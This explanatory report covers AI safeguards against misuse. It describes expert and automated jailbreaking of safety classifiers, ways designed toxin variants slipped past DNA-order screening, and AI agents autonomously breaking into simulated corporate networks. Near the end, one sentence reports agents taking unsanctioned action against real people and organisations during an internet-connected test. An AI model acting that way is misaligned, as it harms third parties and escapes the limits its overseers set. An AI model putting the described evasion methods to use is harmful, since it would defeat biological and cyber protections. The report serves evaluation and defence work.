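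The evidence on resistance to jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. If the final version were no better than the older system, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. This combined comparison is better evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps, although the rewards and questions changed between rounds.

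Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants also found none for the intermediate two-stage design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' lack of success is therefore a poor guide to what specialists can do.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI employs such specialists, and its figures of ten minutes and seven hours come from two tests on biological misuse. The shorter time was for the earlier system, where the specialists found and used a vulnerability that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak. AISI does not name the systems but notes that the two attacks worked about equally well once the specialists had them.

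The 40-fold difference is therefore a ratio of the time one expert red team spent attacking two systems on one subject. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice may be able to use a jailbreak that somebody else has published, and the ten-minute result shows how quickly that can be done. If the attack that took seven hours to find leaks, the next person may need only minutes to use it, until the developer fixes the weakness.

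The AI Security Institute also measured only whether the models complied, so a 40-fold increase in the time needed for a jailbreak does not mean a 40-fold reduction in the chance of an attack.

In one respect the figure may understate the improvement, because the red team had also gained experience between the tests. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team's attacks become more sophisticated each time the defenders make progress. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale that would also account for what a jailbreak enables and how widely it works. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to the scoring system for ordinary software vulnerabilities.

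### Finding, repairing and testing again

AISI also helps developers fix the weaknesses it finds, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI had released both products, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

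OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from this work. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining its classifiers. AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful material pass unchecked, and that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

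The testers had considerable advantages over a real attacker. They could use versions of the models with some protections removed, read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and see the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI had also switched off its system for banning accounts. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have banned a real attacker during such an attempt. This is plausible, but the exercise could not test it with bans switched off, and a banned user may return with another account.

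CAISI, working on a different problem, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day but gives no comparable repair times for the biological jailbreaks. Retraining a classifier may not be as fast as fixing a software bug.

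According to VentureBeat, 16 other researchers with relevant PhDs made 110 attempts against ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of these attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The testers could practise on an unprotected model before moving to better-protected ones, and could see the classifiers' scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that the company patched. One universal jailbreak revealed a flaw in the design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them to address the whole class of attack.

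Nearly everything public about these exercises comes from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that credits the access both companies provided. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is also short and mentions "concrete security improvements". Neither reports how long a jailbreak took before and after the repairs. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without those figures.

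### Who is protected, and against what

Most of this work has gone into biology, and only some developers have done it. When Davies compared recent models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The difference between biology and other subjects within a single model could be even larger, partly because a classifier trained on biology doesn't detect fraud, for example. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to protect, because a strict classifier gets in the way of fewer people. It also found gaps within single subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

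In July 2026, FAR.AI compared how much it cost to defeat different developers' safeguards. Its software combined known techniques into new attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a universal attack cost under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, compared with an estimated $14,000 or more for the two best-protected models.

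These estimates cover the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own tools and assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Some developers have not fixed known weaknesses. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without changes on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% for low-skill attackers in every domain tested.

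Newer models also still differ in how well their safeguards resist chemical and biological misuse. The security company Gray Swan tests how often a single attempt gets past them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists mid-November 2026 success rates for chemical misuse of 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological misuse, the rate against Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. At that rate, if attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 47% of the time, although one such success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

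The evidence that a model's general ability explains little of this variation (the R² of 0.097) comes from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents with a range of malicious requests. AISI measured ability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack (a correlation of about 0.31). The competition was not specifically about biology, so it is weaker evidence about the classifiers described here.

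A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer does not also improve the classifier. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the model may understand an exchange that the classifier cannot follow. Greater capability in the classifier does help, as Sharma and colleagues found when they trained larger classifiers.

### Endless patching, or a higher price

One view of this history is that developers will never finish patching their safeguards. By late 2025 AISI had jailbroken every system it tested, and its automated attacks of 2026 lowered the cost of defeating even strong classifiers. Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. On this view, attackers only learn from each repair where to look next, and passing a test shows only that a safeguard can withstand the attacks its testers thought of.

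The other view is that safeguards don't need to be unbreakable. Locks and passwords are useful even though experts can defeat them, because most people who want to get in lack the skill or won't spend the time. By this standard, a rise from ten minutes to seven hours is a success even though the attack eventually worked.

Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of GPQA questions under two attacks that had evaded the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A novice who cannot tell good advice from bad would struggle to use a model that is wrong half the time. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

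Sharma and colleagues make a related argument about long procedures. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to six of ten questions. Suppose a project has ten steps that each require a detailed answer, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This is simpler than the team's own model, which gives some credit for partial answers. Both versions assume that the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could try again or look up a missing answer elsewhere. Still, the example shows why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, since an attack that worked on every question would raise the chance of getting all ten answers from 0.6% to 100%.

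For an individual product, the stronger argument is that classifiers make attacks take more effort, provided that the developer keeps monitoring accounts and repairing weaknesses. Some repairs address a whole family of attacks, as the exchange classifier did. Automated attacks weaken this argument by replacing expert hours with computing, but they may need many attempts, which would make account-level monitoring more important.

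The gain for society as a whole is much less secure, because an attacker can switch to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak. Whether this matters depends on how much the cheaper model can help the attacker, which FAR.AI's prices do not measure. Over time, more models will reach any given level of ability. Some will have weak safeguards, and others will be downloadable, so users can remove their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute therefore presents strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to lengthen the adaptation buffer, and the benefit depends on how governments and others use the extra time.

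## Screening DNA orders after AI protein design

Some safeguards against biological misuse lie outside the AI system. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, or a dangerous design from a specialised biology model, still has to turn it into physical material, which often means buying DNA. A scientist can send a sequence to a company such as Twist Bioscience or Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) and receive a vial of made-to-order DNA within days. The company can refuse an order even if the customer used a model with no safeguards.

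Companies began screening DNA orders long before today's AI models existed. After scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private groups looked for ways to prevent misuse and, in the mid-2000s, developed screening software for voluntary use, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey describe in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

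### How companies check an order

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a protein, which is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. Screening software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it would produce, with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If the resemblance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the order for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the risk depends on the buyer as well as the sequence, so the company selling the DNA also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

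As with a chatbot's classifier, a stricter threshold also delays more ordinary research. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that in a test of BLAST, the best-known similarity search, an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a pathogen or toxin.

Companies came to compare proteins partly because of an earlier change in technology. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and biologists began routinely rewriting genes to work better in other organisms. The new DNA could look quite unlike the original even though it encoded the same protein. In an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, recalled that many companies were already comparing proteins when this rewriting became routine, and that the rest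 then had to start.

AI protein design weakens this second comparison as well. A protein's amino acid sequence determines the shape it folds into, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. But very different sequences can fold into similar shapes, and AI tools can now propose such sequences. Biologists use these tools to develop medicines, but the same tools, applied to a toxin, might produce a protein that is still toxic but whose sequence no longer resembles any in the database.

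### What the software missed

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available tools to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. Twist and IDT ran the variants through their screening software, which failed to detect them. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that screening software made by Jacob Beal's team at RTX BBN Technologies also missed almost all of 10,000 altered versions of a toxin.

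The researchers then extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and ten viral proteins. They generated about 76,000 variants and tried them on four screening tools. The tools recognised nearly all the proteins in their original form, but their performance on the variants differed widely, and one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

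The software's makers responded with updates that compare proteins more flexibly. The updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, according to the December 2024 preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Detection rates varied between tools, which matters to a company that relies on only one.

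About 30 in 1,000 of these variants would still pass, but an attacker would not know which variants pass or which of them work, which makes the gap harder to exploit. A DNA customer also has to pay for every order and give a name, while someone attacking a chatbot's classifier can try again at almost no cost. A single flagged sequence can also lead the company to examine the whole order. If two variants each had an independent 3% chance of passing, both would pass less than 0.1% of the time. But variants of the same protein probably tend to pass or fail together, so the true figure would be higher.

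### Whether the variants would work

The team worked only on computers, predicting each variant's shape and how closely it matched the original. It made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, called laboratory work an important reality check but said the treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

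A team that included Wittmann therefore ran a laboratory experiment with harmless proteins, much as the uplift trials used harmless laboratory tasks. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describe the outcome as reassuring because the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that keeps its function yet differs enough from the original to evade the repaired software. The result applies only to those tools, and a better one could produce such a protein.

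The *Science* paper therefore provides evidence about the chance of getting past a safeguard, but much less about the chance of causing harm afterwards. It also doesn't show how many people would try. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC's board, says that his company has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years and that the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". His count includes only orders that somebody found suspicious, so it might miss a redesigned toxin that passed the software. Still, the count gives no sign that many attackers are waiting for better design tools.

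### A private warning, a repair, then publication

Horvitz and Wittmann first told the two DNA companies and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity official at the White House called their discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a weakness that defenders do not yet know about and so have had no time to fix. The team also borrowed its response from computer security, assembling a small emergency group to develop fixes in confidence.

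According to Wittmann, the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. The team wrote its initial paper within a month and expanded the study within two months. In about July 2024, it told the IGSC's members about the weakness and where to get the updated software. Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years.

The preprint left out many details. When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked it to restore some of them, and the team, the journal and IBBIS agreed on a compromise. The published paper contains much more detail than the preprint, while IBBIS controls access to three tiers of sensitive material. One tier contains the altered sequences, another adds whether the software flagged each one, and the third contains the computer code. Applicants generally need to belong to a recognisable institution and give a reason for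 wanting the material. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, and they can reply. Horvitz says no scientific publication had used such an arrangement before.

Some experts told the researchers that nobody should ever share this kind of information, because an engineered pandemic could kill so many people. Others replied that defenders cannot protect against a weakness they have not heard of. Openness also lets outsiders check the work. Alexanian found that readers who had seen many vague warnings about AI and biology were more convinced by a paper with data.

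Much of the disagreement is about how much a publication adds to what an attacker could already do. The design tools were public, so anyone with enough expertise could have repeated the basic experiment. A list of the variants that had passed screening would have saved an attacker a good deal of work, but it would also have helped people trying to improve the screening software. Tiered access is a reasonable answer if IBBIS can distinguish those people from attackers.

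Secrecy about individual companies is harder to judge. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. The 2026 follow-up study accordingly identifies the four software providers only by number. But this secrecy also prevents honest customers from rewarding the companies that screen well.

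Because of the long delay, the design tools in the paper were already two years old when it appeared, as Diggans pointed out at the time. He would like someone to repeat the study every six months, the same interval that METR's commentary recommends for laboratory uplift trials.

### Tests of the repaired software

The follow-up study, published in July 2026, tested whether the repaired tools could still recognise the variants from short pieces of their DNA. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces, each between 25 and 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long. Two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

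The study scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that a tool classifies correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences that the tool misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that classified 75% of each correctly would score 0.5, and one that classified 90% correctly would score 0.8. A company's choice of software therefore still makes a considerable difference.

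Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired software is effective against widely used design tools. However, their test of cut-up sequences somewhat favoured the software, because it included only sequences that at least three of the four screening tools had flagged at full length. The test shows that cutting up a recognisable variant does not hide it from the better screening tools, but it gives little information about the variants that had escaped detection before.

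Good software also does not help if a company ships the order anyway. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a red-team exercise in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from 38 providers. Thirty-six of them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the exercise, shipped enough to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Monrad and colleagues have set a goal that 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. On this evidence, ordinary failures to check orders and customers look like a more immediate problem than redesigned proteins.

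### Screening for what a protein does

Any screening method based on resemblance will fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Current tools seem largely unable to do this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a paper by the developers of a free screening system, predicts that DNA screening will limit access to pandemic agents for perhaps many years, but that protein design will gradually undermine it.

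The proposed alternative is to predict what a protein would do, whether or not it resembles a known threat. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and biochemical constraints that a model can learn. It recommends starting with toxins, whose effects are easier to predict than the more complex functions of pathogens. In *Function-aware biosecurity screening*, Mathew (2025) assembled a set of toxins and harmless proteins for testing such systems. The set excludes viral sequences, so a high score would not be evidence that a system can recognise a dangerous virus.

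As of July 2026, no function-based system was ready to screen real orders. Short pieces are particularly difficult because 50 nucleotides may contain too little information to predict function. A company would probably also have to consider the customer and the other sequences the customer had ordered.

Google DeepMind is trying a different approach with SynthID Bio, which adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. DNA companies could use such marks to trace a design's origin. But an attacker could choose a design tool that does not add them, and the tools in the Microsoft study were open source.

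### Who has to screen

In the United States, the rules depend on who pays for the research. A 2024 framework required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy from companies that screened their orders, but it relied mainly on the companies' own word. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the changes, which take full effect in October 2027. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity.)

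Federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. NIST, the US standards agency, will set the standards and run red-team tests of the screening software and the suppliers. Under the policy, benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

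Privately funded laboratories and companies remain outside the policy. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and may be able to undercut those that do. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes several American specialists who welcome it but see other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many older ones in use. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that it exempts the shortest orders. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

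Congress is considering bills that would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells DNA to American customers to screen orders, with audits and red-team tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for compulsory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, for whom a universal rule would remove the advantage of competitors that skip the checks.

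The UK issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Current US policy gives that incentive only to suppliers that want federally funded customers, but a law covering all US sales would extend it to many more.

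## Forecasts of AI hacking ability and their revisions

Hacking needs only a computer and a network connection, both of which an AI agent can use on its own, whereas making a biological weapon also needs physical materials. This also makes hacking easier to test. Researchers can build a network, tell a model to break into it and see how far it gets, which is closer to real hacking than a written virology question is to laboratory work. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and uses the results to estimate how quickly that ability is growing. Since November 2025, models have repeatedly improved faster than AISI estimated.

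### Puzzles, then whole networks

The simpler tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades the puzzles by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for apprentice-level tasks to typically more than ten years for expert-level tasks. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

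No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The figure is an average over five runs, each allowed up to 50 million tokens.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from beginning to end, because a real intruder has to combine many skills and a puzzle tests only one at a time. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

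A long chain of steps can make gradual progress look sudden. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and raising that chance to 98.4% would let it finish 60%. The average number of steps completed is therefore a useful check on the share of attempts finished.

Published scores for the same model also differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, a result AISI announced at the end of April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.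 The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office network.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models whose scores are close. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores means very little. Mythos Preview's improvement is more convincing because the newer version did better on both ranges.

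### Time horizons and doubling times

To compare models over several years, AISI converts their results on the shorter, self-contained tasks into a time horizon. This is how long a task can take a human expert for a model to still complete it at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's tests and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

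The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' time horizon to double. If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. It called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, which allowed for faster growth. Its chart showed task length at a 50% success rate rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months. A security team preparing for an eightfold increase in task length from November 2025 would have until November 2027 at the first rate, but only until about January 2027 at the second.

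Some of the revision may come from the choice of period. The February estimate begins in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The earlier chart included nearly two years of slower progress before that. The starting date also mattered in a separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019, but 5.7 months counting from 2024.

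| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From one-hour to eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 24 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 14 months |
| Lyptus Research | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 29 months |
| Lyptus Research | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 17 months |
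| METR, software tasks | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | 13 months |

AISI calculated the METR row from METR's results. The row covers software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, but the similar rate makes it less likely that AISI's hacking figure is peculiar to the tasks it used.

The doubling times in the table are comparable, but they come from time horizons measured at different success rates, which can't be compared directly. A model can usually manage longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time. For example, a hypothetical model might have a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate and 30 minutes at 80%. If both horizons double every eight months, the first will always be four times the second. AISI found the same eight-month doubling time at both success rates. But someone who put the "over an hour" of mid-2025 on the same chart as Sonnet 4.5's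 16 minutes could wrongly conclude that AI had become much worse at hacking by the autumn.

### When the tasks became too easy

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then also exceeded the revised trend. AISI's set includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

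Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release at the end of September 2025, models would have reached eight hours in late summer 2027. AISI reported the Mythos Preview results in May 2026, more than a year earlier. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but these reservations would have to explain a gap that large.

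By then the models almost never failed the tests, so AISI could not tell how quickly their success rate would drop on longer tasks. It had kept the token limit low so that results stayed comparable over the years, although this understated what the models could do. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

AISI also checked whether its 4.7-month figure depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests the figure is reliable for the period before Mythos Preview, but a stable fit to past results does not guarantee a good forecast. In the May post, AISI said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, and it did not estimate the faster pace.

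### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in The Last Ones, an earlier range. Zero Energy has no such route and has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

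Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models' goal was to take control of the systems in the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

| Range | Model | AISI's results published | Attempts that succeeded |
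|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
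| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and that AISI spent five months building the range. Some news reports combined these figures and said that a model had solved in five hours what took people five months, but nobody timed human attackers on the range.

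AISI also found it striking that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. It had not seen this in earlier ranges, where a model could get further by applying known techniques.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain difficult "for a lot longer". Two models instead solved it on every attempt when it was first used, so it cannot show how much harder a test they could solve. AISI also cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so it cannot convert the result into a new doubling time. Its most recent numerical estimate is therefore still the 4.7 months from February 2026, which is probably too long. Thesis9 reports that AISI revised its forecasts upwards repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence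 that progress is slowing.

GPT-6 Astra was less successful when the security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are an imperfect guide to how difficult a task will be for a model. Time horizons also relate a model's success to how difficult tasks are for humans.

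### What the ranges leave out

A company may notice that it is under attack. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated protection on its computers, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them.

Detection could matter a great deal in a long attack. As an invented example, if defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps and stopped the intruder as soon as they noticed one, only 19% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would still do so. With a 1% chance per step, 72% would. Real steps differ in how visible they are, but results from an unwatched range are still weak evidence of success against a company with a good security team.

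Zero Energy was easier than a real network in other ways. Zorz reports that AISI had to switch off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and that the network ran software without the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although the models had no login credentials. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin inside it.

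The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, which could have made the attack harder by offering fewer ways in, or easier by leaving less to search. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, and guidance from a person or a larger budget might have produced better results. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI kept Zero Energy offline. Testing on live networks would be more realistic but also more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test with internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

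The evidence supports a narrower claim than some headlines made. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. By December it had found that models could break into a better-protected network by routes the network's designers had not planted. How models would do against people trying to stop them is still unknown. But an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can tolerate a low success rate. If an attempt cost $168 and one in twenty succeeded, each success would cost about $3,400.

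The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The NCSC published it alongside the Zero Energy results, without waiting for a test with defenders.

### Early access for defenders

Developers cannot prevent this kind of misuse just by blocking dangerous topics. A company trying to repair its software has to find the same weaknesses as a criminal trying to exploit them, and the two may send a model identical requests. Developers have therefore begun to decide who may use a model's full hacking ability, as well as which questions it will answer.

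Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the general public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and added about 150 more on 2 June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it also widened vetted security teams' access to models with reduced safeguards.

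OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who pass its checks fewer refusals. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI limits a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor, through a trusted-access programme called Daybreak. Everyone else gets a stricter version. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so its results do not show what the public could do with the product.

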